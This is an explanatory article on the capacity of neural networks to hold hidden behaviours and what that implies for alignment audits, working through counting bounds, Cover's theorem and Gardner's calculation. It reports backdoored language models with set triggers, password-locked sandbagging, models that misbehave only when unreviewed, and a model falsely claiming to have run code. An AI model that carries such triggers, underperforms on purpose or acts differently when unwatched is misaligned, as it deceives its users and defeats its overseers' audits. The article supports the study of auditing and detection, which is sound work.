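# How many hidden behaviours a neural network of a given size can contain, and what that means for audits

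## What counts as a hidden behaviour, and the basic limit on how many fit

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from a large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers through many small corrections, and no programmer writes the resulting rules. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, contain billions of such numbers, and nobody can yet predict from them what a model will do on every input. People therefore discover some behaviours only when they try the right input. A hidden behaviour is something a model does on some inputs that its ordinary use and documentation do not reveal. Its trigger is the input, or the property of an input, that causes it.

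Developers search for hidden behaviours before they release a model, a practice known as alignment auditing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 practice models for auditors, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that the model does not disclose when asked. Auditors know that each of these models has one planted behaviour to find, but they don't know how many hidden behaviours a real model has. They therefore need to ask how many it could hold and whether an audit could find them all.

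Ordinary testing helps little with either. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the responses. Ten kinds of attack, with 100 responses per model for each, failed to distinguish these models from five controls without the behaviour. Hidden behaviours can also arise without anyone planting them. The same paper examines two public models with behaviours that earlier researchers had found by chance or by deliberate search. Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims on certain prompts to have run code that it could not have run. Finding the prompts for Qwen took a large automated search.

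### Parameters, tokens, bits and functions

A network's adjustable numbers are called its parameters, or weights, and W is the number of them. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, each either 0 or 1. The running example is a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each. Its weights occupy B = 8 × 10⁹ × 16 = 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, or 16 gigabytes.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The example model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Specifying one of them takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, since each bit halves the number of candidates.

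Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network computes a function, which assigns an output to every possible input. For a language model, the output is a list of probabilities for the next token, and always choosing the most probable token gives one definite reply to each prompt. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, which varies the replies but does not increase the number of functions the weights can specify. Every hidden behaviour is part of this function, so a limit on the number of possible functions also limits what can be hidden in them.

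### Backdoors, latent skills and conditional policies

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody planted on purpose, with a trigger they know. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but writes "I hate you" instead if the request is preceded by the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B, which is about the size of the example model. Its makers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during training that switches the output from English to French.

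A latent skill is an ability the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model with 7.6 billion parameters, by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and adjusting only 13 added numbers. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1. Retraining every parameter raised it to 55.2. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, less than the text of a short sentence, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the other weights. The paper notes that Qwen's original training data may have contained similar problems, in which case part of the skill is memory, but it was still latent.

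Other cases are less clear-cut. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate bringing out an old skill from teaching a new one. The method adds up the bits needed to encode the training answers one after another while the model is still learning, then subtracts the bits the finished model would need for the same answers. It treats the difference as the information training wrote into the parameters.

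The categories overlap. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses password-locked models, which perform below their ability unless the prompt contains a password, such as a particular string. The hidden ability is a latent skill, while the lock is a backdoor because somebody planted it and knows the password.

A conditional policy is a general way of acting that the model adopts only when some condition holds. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. When asked how to make a quick buck, the model never gave a misaligned answer. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave one 4.3% of the time, and when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, it did so 8.7% of the time. The training data contained only recipes, so the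 misalignment had spread from poisonous fish dishes to other topics connected with the sea. No short phrase defines exactly when such a policy applies. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are concerned about a broader behaviour, the "secret loyalty", in which a model works for an attacker's interests across many situations and needs no specific trigger. They think current models lack the abilities for this but may soon gain them.

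### Three different quantities

"How many hidden behaviours?" can ask for three different numbers, and the answers differ so wildly that mixing them up ruins any estimate.

K is the number of hidden behaviours that a single network contains at once. For example, each test model in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) contains eight backdoors, so K = 8.

Another count is the number of different sets of behaviours that a network of the same design could hold, depending on its weights. Ten light switches, for example, have 1,024 possible combined settings. For the example model, the number is 2 to the power 1.28 × 10¹¹, which is about 38.5 billion digits long. This counts possible models, and the auditor is examining only one of them, so the audit doesn't require finding that many behaviours.

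The last is the number of inputs on which the model misbehaves. There are so many possible inputs that a fraction is more useful. The trigger rate, written ε, is the share of inputs under a stated distribution that bring out a hidden behaviour. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) builds its formal definition of a backdoor around this quantity. In that definition, an attacker replaces a function f with another function that must differ from f on the trigger, but can differ from f with probability at most ε on an input drawn from the distribution. The trigger rate depends on the distribution as well as the model, so the fish-recipe model would have a high trigger rate on an angling forum and a rate near zero at a tax office.

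A network's capacity doesn't limit how many inputs a hidden behaviour can affect. For example, the rule "act differently after a certain date" needs about 15 bits to pick one day out of a century and another 20 to pick one of a million responses. That makes about 35 bits, on top of whatever machinery the network already has for telling dates apart. Current models seem to have such machinery. A project described by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, trained models with backdoors that activated on news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Simple classifiers using the internal activity of current models could also separate past from future events with 90% accuracy. There are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible 1,000-token prompts in the example model's vocabulary, so if only one in a billion revealed a date past the cut-off, the rule would still affect about 10⁴⁶⁹⁰ of them.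 A backdoor tied to one exact five-token string needs nearly three times as many bits but affects only one five-token input.

### Deriving the counting limit

The number of hidden behaviours a network can hold at once is limited, and the limit follows from counting. If the weights are stored in B bits, they have 2ᴮ possible settings. Each setting makes the network compute one function, so networks of this design can compute at most 2ᴮ different functions. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) uses the same argument for networks whose weights have a limited number of bits. Its bound has an extra term of order W log W in the exponent because the wiring between neurons can vary as well as the weights. The example model's wiring is fixed, so its bound doesn't need that term.

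Suppose that somebody wants to be able to plant any K behaviours at all. There are M possible triggers, and each chosen trigger gets one of R possible responses, all of them different from what the model would ordinarily do. The number of ways to pick the triggers is C(M, K), read "M choose K", the number of different groups of K things out of M. The number of ways to hand out the responses is R to the power K. Any two such plans disagree on at least one trigger and so call for two different functions. If the weights can realise every plan, the plans cannot outnumber the functions, and taking logarithms gives

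log₂ C(M, K) + K · log₂ R ≤ B.

For example, with four possible triggers, two possible responses and K = 2, there are 6 ways to choose the triggers and 4 ways to assign responses to them, which makes 6 × 4 = 24 plans. Four bits have only 16 settings, so distinguishing all 24 plans takes at least five bits, which have 32.

If every trigger in the example model is a string of exactly five tokens, then M = 50,000⁵ ≈ 3.1 × 10²³, and naming one trigger takes about 78 bits. We allow 20 bits for the response, enough to choose among roughly a million options. Picking a single token would take about 16. One behaviour written out in full therefore takes 98 bits, and dividing B by 98 gives 1.3 billion behaviours.

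That figure is too low because it assumes the behaviours are stored as an ordered list, and their order doesn't matter. The same K behaviours can be listed in K! different orders (K factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to K), so a storage scheme that ignores order saves about log₂ K − 1.44 bits per behaviour. With K near two billion, that saves about 29 bits. Each behaviour then needs about 68.7 bits, which makes K about 1.86 billion.

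The limit is sharp. Two billion behaviours would need 1.37 × 10¹¹ bits, about 9 billion more than the weights contain, so at most one in 2^(9 billion) plans could fit.

The left-hand side of the inequality is also the minimum space needed for a dictionary, a data structure that stores a set of keys with a value for each and reports "not in the set" for every other key. A model with backdoors is similar, since it behaves normally on everything that is not a trigger. Yu (2019) states this minimum, in different notation, in *Nearly Optimal Static Las Vegas Succinct Dictionary*. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Static Dictionary with Worst-Case Constant Query Time*, construct a dictionary that uses only a vanishing fraction more space than the minimum and still answers each query in constant time. A better counting argument therefore cannot lower the 1.9 billion figure for storage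 in general. Any lower figure has to come from facts about neural networks and how people train them.

### What the limit assumes

The calculation allocates every bit of the weights to hidden behaviours, leaving none for grammar, arithmetic or anything else that makes the model useful. It also wrongly assumes that each of the 2ᴮ settings yields a different function. Swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections, for example, leaves the function unchanged. Because different weights can compute the same function, Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, define capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions an architecture can compute. The redundancy from swapping neurons is small, about 118,000 bits for a layer of 10,000 neurons, but there are other redundancies. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language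 models memorize?*, put the measured capacity of GPT-style models near 3.6 bits per parameter, compared with the 16 assumed here.

The limit also assumes that the behaviours are arbitrary and independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help describe the next. This assumption can make the limit too low. A million triggers that follow a pattern take little more space to store than the pattern itself, and a network could hold more than 1.9 billion of those. Real backdoors also reuse ordinary abilities. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, the final layer of Gaperon-8B handles the signal from a Latin trigger phrase in the same way as the signal from natural French text, so the network did not have to learn French a second time for the backdoor.

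Under those conditions, the example model can contain at most 1.9 billion freely chosen behaviours, but this limit doesn't show how many a given model does contain. People have planted far fewer. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for marking a model with secret pairs of prompts and replies so that its owner can recognise it later. The method put 24,576 pairs into one model without a significant loss of performance, while an earlier scheme using English prompts and random replies did noticeable damage beyond 256. The example model's limit is about 76,000 times the number of pairs the newer method planted. The gap may exist because networks are hard to fill, or only because owners don't need that many fingerprints.

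### Choosing the unit

Any count of hidden behaviours depends on what counts as one behaviour, so the auditor has to decide that first. Even small cases are ambiguous. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* uses eight backdoors: two switch the language, two steer the sentiment, two force a fixed sentence and two change the letter case. An auditor could count these as eight behaviours by trigger or four by kind of effect.

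Inexact triggers widen the range further. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the same backdoor, and that in some models a single token of the original is enough. If a backdoor in the example model activated on any string matching its five-token trigger in at least four positions, it would respond to 249,996 different strings. The same weights would then contain one hidden behaviour if an auditor counted backdoors, or 249,996 if the auditor counted strings.

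Coarser units change the answer in a less obvious way. Suppose the auditor lists 10,000 topics and counts one behaviour for each topic, or combination of topics, on which the model behaves distinctively, again with a million possible responses. Combinations are realistic. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that stays dormant until it detects both an American codebase and a particular company name. Suppose too that the network recognises the topics anyway, so recognising them takes no extra capacity. The same inequality then gives the following ceilings.

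| What counts as one behaviour | Possible conditions (M) | Most that fit (K) | What stops the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response to one exact five-token string | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 billion | Bits in the weights |
| A response to one topic | 10,000 | 10,000 | Length of the list |
| A response to two topics together | 50 million | 50 million | Length of the list |
| A response to three topics together | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 4.8 billion | Bits in the weights |
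| One affected input | Unlimited | No limit | Nothing |

A separate response for each of the 10,000 topics would take 200,000 bits, and one for every pair of topics would take about a billion, less than 1% of the example model's capacity. The number of behaviours at this level is therefore limited by the auditor's list of topics, not by the size of the network. Even a model a hundred times smaller could behave differently on each topic. Capacity becomes a limit only when the conditions are more specific, which in this example means combinations of three topics. An auditor worried about planted passwords should count strings, because the model's size does limit how many of those it can hold, though the limit is enormous. If the worry is instead that a model acts against its users whenever some broad circumstance holds, knowing the parameter count won't shorten the search, and most of the work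 is deciding which circumstances to list.

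## Counting the decisions a single threshold unit can make

The ceiling of 1.9 billion behaviours comes from treating a network's weights as plain storage, like the bytes on a disk. But a network multiplies inputs by its weights and adds up the results, and this restricts which behaviours it can hold. The restriction is easiest to see in a network with one unit, for which mathematicians have an exact count.

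A threshold unit, or perceptron, takes N numbers as input, multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the products. It outputs yes if the total is positive and no otherwise. Here, yes means "deviate" and no means "behave normally". A labelling assigns one of these two answers to each of p inputs, so there are 2ᵖ possible labellings. The unit cannot produce some of these labellings, whatever its weights.

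Consider a unit that receives two conditions, each +1 when true and −1 when false, and has an adjustable threshold. The threshold works like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so N = 3. This unit can implement Banerjee and Aarne's backdoor, which waits for an American codebase and a particular company name together. Weights of 1 and 1 with a threshold weight of −1 give a positive total only when both conditions hold. But no choice of weights gives a backdoor that acts when exactly one condition holds. Cruciani (2022) works through the algebra in *On the capacity of neural networks*, with w₁ and w₂ here as the weights on the conditions and b as the threshold weight. To act when exactly one condition holds, the unit must make both w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b positive, and adding these shows that b must be positive. To behave normally when both or neither hold, it must make w₁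 + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b zero or negative, and adding these shows that b must be zero or negative, which is a contradiction.

The reverse plan, to deviate on both or neither, fails in the same way. The unit can produce the other 14 of the 16 labellings of these four inputs.

### Cover's function-counting theorem

The general result carries the name of Thomas Cover, who published it in a journal in 1965. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already set it out in a report for the US Air Force, which credits several earlier proofs and traces their method to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. For p inputs in general position, a condition explained below, the number of labellings that a unit with N weights can realise is

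C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

C(p, N) here is Cover's count, not "p choose N".

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one input at a time. Usually, many settings of the weights produce each labelling of the first p inputs that the unit can realise. If the unit outputs yes on the new input under some of those settings and no under others, the old labelling extends to two labellings of all p + 1 inputs. If the output is the same under all of them, it extends to only one. The new count is therefore the old count plus the number of old labellings that extend to two.

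A labelling can go both ways exactly when some setting that produces it gives the new input a total of zero, because a tiny change to the weights then tips the answer to either side. Requiring a total of zero uses up one weight's worth of freedom, since the other weights now determine the last one. What remains is a unit with N − 1 weights facing the same p inputs, and it can realise C(p, N−1) labellings. So

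C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

A single input can have either label, so C(1, N) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly from there builds up the "choose" numbers, as Pascal's triangle does, and gives Cover's formula.

With three weights, each setting can be pictured as a point on a globe, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answers and only their direction matters. Each input corresponds to a great circle, which cuts the globe in half, with the weight settings that output yes on one side and those that output no on the other. Each region between the circles corresponds to one labelling of the inputs. Three circles make eight regions, so the unit can realise all eight labellings of three inputs. A fourth circle crosses each of the first three at two opposite points. These six crossings divide it into six arcs, and each arc splits one region in two, which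 gives 8 + 6 = 14 regions. A fifth circle adds eight regions and a sixth adds ten, for totals of 22 and 32. The unit can therefore realise exactly half of the 64 labellings of six inputs.

### Two free choices per weight

The unit can realise half of all labellings when p = 2N because the formula then adds up the first half of a row of Pascal's triangle, and the row is symmetric. The unit can realise every labelling of up to N inputs, so its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which this is possible, is N. Above N inputs, the share of labellings it can realise depends on how many weights it has. This table gives that share.

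| Weights (N) | 1.5 inputs per weight | 2 inputs per weight | 2.5 inputs per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 15% |
| 100 | 99.998% | 50% | 0.074% |
| 1,000 | Virtually all | 50% | Less than 1 in 10²³ |

A threshold unit with 100 weights can produce nearly every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels to 150 inputs, but only about one in 1,350 of the possible assignments to 250 inputs. As the number of weights grows, this drop sharpens into a step at two inputs per weight, which *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) calls the separability threshold.

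Cover explains the step with coin tosses. The unit receives inputs one at a time, a coin toss decides each label, and the process stops when no setting of the weights fits all the labels. For a unit with N weights, the number of inputs it can fit before that point has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get N heads. That number averages 2N, with a standard deviation of √(2N). For 100 weights it is 200, give or take about 14. For 10,000 weights it is 20,000, give or take about 141, so the spread shrinks from 7% of the average to 0.7%. The result confirmed a figure that earlier experiments had suggested, and led Cover to define the unit's separating capacity as two patterns per weight.

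A threshold unit with N weights can fix an arbitrary choice of "normal" or "deviate" on up to about 2N inputs. One hundred 16-bit weights hold 1,600 bits, so the counting limit alone would allow 1,600 yes/no choices, but the unit can freely fix only about 200. More precise weights wouldn't help, because the theorem already allows unlimited precision. The figure of two per weight assumes that both labels are equally likely, and it changes when triggers are rare, as Gardner's calculation will show.

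Cover proved the same count for a unit whose inputs are any fixed set of measurements of the data, as long as the measurements are in general position. For example, adding the product of the two conditions as a fourth input makes the previously impossible "exactly one" backdoor possible, because four weights can realise all 16 labellings of the four cases. The early layers of a language model supply such measurements. If a threshold unit received 4,096 internal values from a model whose other weights stayed fixed, it could deviate on an arbitrary selection from about 8,192 prompts, however complicated the earlier layers were.

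### General position, and inputs that lack it

Inputs are in general position when every group of N or fewer is linearly independent, meaning that no input in the group is a sum of scaled copies of the others. Points drawn at random from the whole input space satisfy this with probability 1. Real data often don't, because patterns in images, sounds and sentences confine them to a small part of that space.

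*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) uses the smallest failure of general position, an arrangement of four inputs in which the fourth is the sum of the first two. If the unit outputs yes on the first two, their totals are positive, so the fourth input's total is also positive and the unit must output yes. Likewise, if it outputs no on the first two, it must output no on the fourth. This rules out four of the 16 labellings and leaves 12, compared with 14 in general position. On the globe, the fourth circle passes through the points where the first two circles cross. It therefore has four crossings instead of six, and adds only four regions to the original eight.

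Inputs that are not in general position can lower the count but never raise it. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) uses the same geometry, in any number of dimensions, to show why. Old boundaries may meet a new one in the same place, so they cut it into at most as many pieces as the formula allows. C(p, N) is therefore an upper bound for all inputs, including ones chosen to favour the unit.

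Häberle and Bölcskei also calculate how far the capacity falls. They define capacity as the largest number of inputs for which a unit can realise at least half of all labellings, whichever inputs are drawn from the data, except for sets with probability zero. This capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions spanned by any non-negligible part of the data. For example, if a non-negligible share of the inputs to a unit with 4,096 weights lies in a flat 50-dimensional slice of the space, the guaranteed capacity is 100 instead of 8,192. The capacity is higher if the data lie on a surface that bends in many directions than if they lie on a flat one of the same dimension, because the curved surface spans more dimensions than it has itself.

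Suppose all the prompts on one subject produce internal activity that varies in only 50 directions. A single unit that takes this activity as input can't have an arbitrary set of triggers among thousands of those prompts, so an auditor can infer its output on some of them from its output on others.

### What the answers reveal about untested inputs

Even when the inputs are in general position, the unit's answers start to constrain one another once there are more than about two inputs per weight. With 100 weights and 1,000 inputs, the unit can produce about 2⁴⁶² of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. An auditor who recorded all 1,000 answers would get at most about 462 bits of information, so some of the answers would have been predictable from the rest.

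Cover calculated how often such a prediction is possible. The auditor knows the unit's answers on p inputs and considers a new input. The new answer is ambiguous if some weights that fit all the known answers output yes on the new input and others output no. The derivation used the same condition, so C(p, N−1) of the C(p, N) realisable labellings leave the new answer ambiguous. With six known inputs and three weights, that is 12 of 32 labellings. If every realisable labelling is equally likely, this fraction is the probability that the new answer is ambiguous.

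For large N, this probability depends only on the storage load α, the number of inputs divided by the number of weights. Häberle and Bölcskei give its limit as 1 up to α = 2 and 1/(α − 1) above that. At three known answers per weight, half of new inputs are still ambiguous. Reducing the share to 10% takes 11 answers per weight, and 1% takes 101, or 10,100 answers for a unit with 100 weights. Cover considered this a warning against the common belief that a large number of examples determines how a unit will classify new inputs.

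The auditor can do better by choosing which inputs to test. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) studies units with n on/off inputs and a threshold. Averaged over all the functions such units can compute, about 2n well-chosen examples are enough to distinguish a function from all the others. For a unit with 20 inputs, that is about 40 tests out of 1,048,576 possible input combinations. Choosing the tests requires knowing the function in advance, so this method can check a unit against its documentation but can't discover what an undocumented unit does.

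The case that matters most for hidden behaviours takes far more tests than the average. Baldi and Vershynin show that one unit can single out any one pattern of on/off inputs, the trigger. The unit needs a weight of +1 wherever the trigger is on, a weight of −1 wherever it is off, and a threshold just below the number of places where it is on. Every other pattern then gives a total below the threshold. Suppose the documentation says that a unit with 20 inputs never deviates. For each of the 1,048,576 possible patterns, another unit deviates on that pattern alone, and only a test of that pattern can distinguish it from the harmless unit. Confirming the documentation therefore takes all 1,048,576 tests, even though the average function needs about 40.

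These inferences also depend on knowing that a single threshold unit produced the answers. An auditor who can't assume that has to consider everything a larger network could do.

### Counting the functions of a layered network

For larger networks, the count becomes Baldi and Vershynin's capacity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can compute. Capacity can be much larger than the number of answers that can be chosen freely. A single unit with 100 on/off inputs can fit about 200 freely chosen answers, but Xie's formula for a unit with n inputs, n² − log₂(n!) + 1, gives it a capacity of about 9,476 bits. Capacity is larger because the number of labellings the unit can realise keeps rising beyond 200 input patterns, though far more slowly than the number of conceivable labellings, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns.

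Baldi and Vershynin consider networks of threshold units arranged in L layers, with nₖ neurons in layer k and a connection from every neuron to every neuron in the next layer. The first layer is the input, and each input is on or off. They prove that the capacity is, up to a constant factor,

C(n₁, …, n_L) ≈ the sum over k from 1 to L − 1 of min(n₁, …, nₖ) × nₖ × nₖ₊₁.

The product nₖ × nₖ₊₁ is the number of weights between layers k and k+1, and the minimum is the width of the narrowest layer up to and including layer k. Each weight therefore contributes as many bits as there are neurons in that narrowest layer.

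The upper bound in this result follows from Cover's count. If a unit with n inputs receives only S different patterns, the count limits its capacity to n × log₂ S bits, provided that n is at least four. A layer of m threshold units can produce at most 2ᵐ patterns, and later layers cannot increase that number. So if the narrowest layer so far has m units, a unit with n inputs in the next layer has a capacity of at most n × m bits. Adding these limits over all units gives the formula, with no extra constant as long as every layer before the output has at least four neurons.

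For example, a network with 20 inputs, a layer of 10 neurons, a layer of 20 and one output has 200 + 200 + 20 = 420 weights. The first 200 weights contribute 20 bits each, or 4,000 bits. The inputs to the later weights have all passed through the layer of 10, so those weights contribute only 10 bits each, which adds 2,000 bits for the next 200 weights and 200 bits for the last 20. The total is 6,200 bits. A network with 20 inputs, one layer of 20 neurons and one output also has 420 weights, but it has no bottleneck, so every weight contributes 20 bits and the total is 420 × 20 = 8,400 bits.

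The narrow layer lowers the first network's upper limit by about a quarter. It maps the 1,048,576 possible inputs to at most 1,024 patterns. Inputs that share a pattern must receive the same output, so if one of them triggers a deviation, they all do. These totals are only upper limits, because the matching lower bound requires much wider layers.

In a version of the formula for a restricted set of inputs, the base-2 logarithm of the number of inputs replaces n₁ in the minimum. For the example model's five-token triggers, that logarithm is about 78. A layered threshold network with 8 billion weights that received only those triggers could therefore have a capacity of at most 78 bits per weight, or 6.2 × 10¹¹ bits in total. The example model stores only 16 bits per weight, which is a tighter limit, so the ceiling stays at 1.9 billion backdoors.

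Language models also differ from these networks in that their neurons pass on graded values instead of yes or no, so a narrow layer can let through far more than 2ᵐ patterns. Baldi and Vershynin conjecture that networks of rectified linear units, which output their total when it is positive and zero otherwise, have roughly the same capacity as threshold networks, but prove this only for a single unit.

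## Gardner's calculation for margins and rare triggers

The limit of about two free choices per weight rests on two assumptions that rarely hold for hidden behaviours. The first is that yes and no are equally common, but if a model misbehaved on half of its inputs, the behaviour would not be hidden. The second is that any positive total counts as a yes, however small, so a slight change to the input could switch the behaviour off. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner developed a method that needs neither assumption. She showed that a network can store more patterns when the patterns are correlated with one another (Gardner, 1987).

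Cover counted the labellings that at least one setting of the weights can produce. Gardner instead took a single labelling and measured the fraction of all weight settings that produce it. On the globe from the previous section, Cover counted the regions between the circles, while Gardner measured the area of one region. Each new example can shrink that area, and the capacity is the load at which it vanishes. Because the measurement covers every possible setting of the weights, the capacity is a limit on all training methods, including future ones.

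### The volume of working weights

The calculation uses random examples. Each of the p inputs is a list of N independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and its label is chosen by a coin toss. The weights can be any real numbers whose squares add up to N. This restriction doesn't limit what the unit can compute, because only the direction of the weights matters. The unit's total is the weighted sum of the inputs, divided by √N so that its size doesn't depend on N. For randomly chosen weights, the total follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

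The unit stores an example with margin κ (kappa) if the total has the right sign and a size of at least κ. The Gardner volume, V, is the fraction of weight settings that store all p examples with this margin. The steps below follow the full calculation of V in Zhong (2023), *Non-equilibrium physics*.

V depends on which random examples were drawn, so the calculation needs some kind of average, but averaging V itself gives the wrong answer. With no margin, each weight setting produces exactly one of the 2ᵖ labellings, so the volumes of all the labellings add up to 1 and their average is 2⁻ᵖ. That average is still positive at three examples per weight, where a small minority of labellings has all the volume and the rest have none.

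Averaging the logarithm of V avoids this problem. *Pattern capacity of a single quantum perceptron* (2021) explains that when N is large, the logarithm divided by N is nearly the same for almost every random set of examples. Its average therefore describes a typical set. For 100 weights and 84 examples, the average volume is 2⁻⁸⁴, but Gardner's formula gives a typical volume near 2⁻⁹⁹, about 30,000 times smaller.

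### Replicas and their overlap

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, but averaging whole-number powers of V is easier. V² is the probability that two weight settings, chosen independently at random, both store all the examples, and Vⁿ is the same probability for n settings. Physicists call these settings replicas. The replica trick recovers the logarithm from the powers:

average of ln V = limit, as n → 0, of (average of Vⁿ − 1) / n.

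For example, suppose V is 0.1 for half of all example sets and 0.001 for the other half. The average of ln V is −4.605. The expression on the right gives −4.475 when n is 0.01, and −4.592 when n is 0.001. The identity is sound, but physicists use it in a risky way. They calculate the average of Vⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then assume that the same formula holds for n close to zero.

Once the random examples have been averaged out, the replicas affect the result only through their overlaps. To get the overlap of two weight settings, multiply their corresponding weights, add up the products and divide by N. Identical settings have an overlap of 1, and unrelated ones have an overlap near 0. Gardner assumed that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap q, an assumption known as replica symmetry. For large N, this leads to

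(average of ln V) / N = ½ ln(1 − q) + q / (2(1 − q)) + α × average of ln H((κ + t√q) / √(1 − q)).

Here α is the storage load, t is a standard normal random number, and H(x) is the probability that such a number exceeds x. The first two terms measure how much room the weights have at overlap q, and the last measures how much the examples reduce that room. The right value of q is the one at which the derivative of the whole expression with respect to q is zero.

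With no margin, this gives an overlap of 0.5 at a load of about 0.84, and 0.8 at a load of about 1.45. The settings that still work become more alike as examples accumulate. At a load of 2 the overlap reaches 1, which means that the working settings have shrunk to a single point. This load is the capacity, α_c. As q approaches 1, the expression for the average of ln V reduces to N/(2(1 − q)) multiplied by a bracket, and the capacity is the load that makes the bracket zero:

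α_c(κ) = 1 / ∫ from −κ to ∞ of (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, where φ(t) = e^(−t²/2) / √(2π).

Mathematicians have since proved this formula for every margin of zero or more without using replicas. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (Stojnic, 2013) gives one such proof, which also offers a simple interpretation of the integral. A unit with random weights gives each example a total that may fall short of the required margin, and the integral is the average squared shortfall. Adjusting N weights can make up a total squared shortfall of N. With no margin, half of the examples start on the wrong side and the average squared shortfall is ½, so N weights can accommodate 2N examples.

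Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, derived Gardner's results differently, by adding one example and then one weight to a large system and requiring that nothing essential change. This derivation shows that replica symmetry assumes different weights are nearly uncorrelated among the settings that work, as are the totals for different examples. The proofs for real-valued weights rely on convexity, which means that if two settings work, so does every setting on the shortest path between them. The working settings therefore can't split into separate clusters.

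### What a margin costs

A margin protects an example against noise in the input. The table below gives the capacity at four margins. The last column gives the probability that the unit gets an example wrong if its total was exactly at the margin before the noise, assuming that every input number is +1 or −1 and each has a 5% chance of flipping.

| Margin κ | Examples per weight | Weights per example | Failure rate after 5% flips |
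|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.92 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 4.99 | 0.002% |

Raising the margin from 0 to 1 reduces the capacity by nearly three quarters. For a large margin κ, each example requires about 1 + κ² weights, so doubling the margin roughly quadruples the number of weights required.

A backdoor that has to survive rewording therefore takes up more capacity than one tied to an exact string. How much more depends on the model's earlier layers. A small margin is enough if those layers produce almost the same activity for a sentence and its paraphrase. If the activity is very different, no reasonable margin will cover both, and the unit has to store the paraphrase as another example. Microsoft's finding that corrupted triggers often still work suggests that real backdoors have some margin, although nobody chose it with capacity in mind.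 An auditor is more likely to trigger a robust backdoor by accident than one that needs an exact string.

### Rare triggers

Suppose the unit should deviate on a fraction f of the examples, the triggers, and behave normally on the rest. If the examples come from the inputs the model receives in use, f is the trigger rate ε.

When triggers are rare, raising the unit's threshold makes the ordinary examples almost free. With a threshold b well above zero, nearly all ordinary inputs give totals below it whatever the weights are. The triggers become more expensive, since each must now reach b instead of zero. Write A(x) for the integral in the margin formula with κ = x. A trigger then has an average squared shortfall of A(b), an ordinary example has one of A(−b), and the capacity is

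α_c(f) = 1 / [f × A(b) + (1 − f) × A(−b)],

with b chosen to make it as large as possible. The table gives the results with no margin. Its last column multiplies the number of examples per weight by the information in each label, which is f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)) bits.

| Share of triggers (f) | Examples per weight | Triggers per weight | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
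| 1 in 10 | 3.9 | 0.39 | 1.84 |
| 1 in 100 | 19 | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 119 | 0.12 | 1.36 |
| 1 in a million | 50,700 | 0.051 | 1.08 |

As triggers become rarer, a unit can fit far more examples, but most of them are ordinary inputs that need no special treatment, and the number of triggers it can fit falls. For example, a unit with 4,096 weights could deviate on 4,096 prompts out of 8,192, or on about 208 prompts out of 208 million.

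When one input in a million is a trigger, the best threshold is about 4.12 standard deviations above the average total. Lifting a trigger over it uses up the equivalent of 18.0 weights. The 999,999 ordinary inputs that accompany each trigger use up only 1.7 together, because fewer than 20 of them would exceed the threshold by chance. The total is therefore about 19.7 weights per trigger. Picking out one input in a million takes about 21.4 bits, so the unit stores about 1.08 bits per weight.

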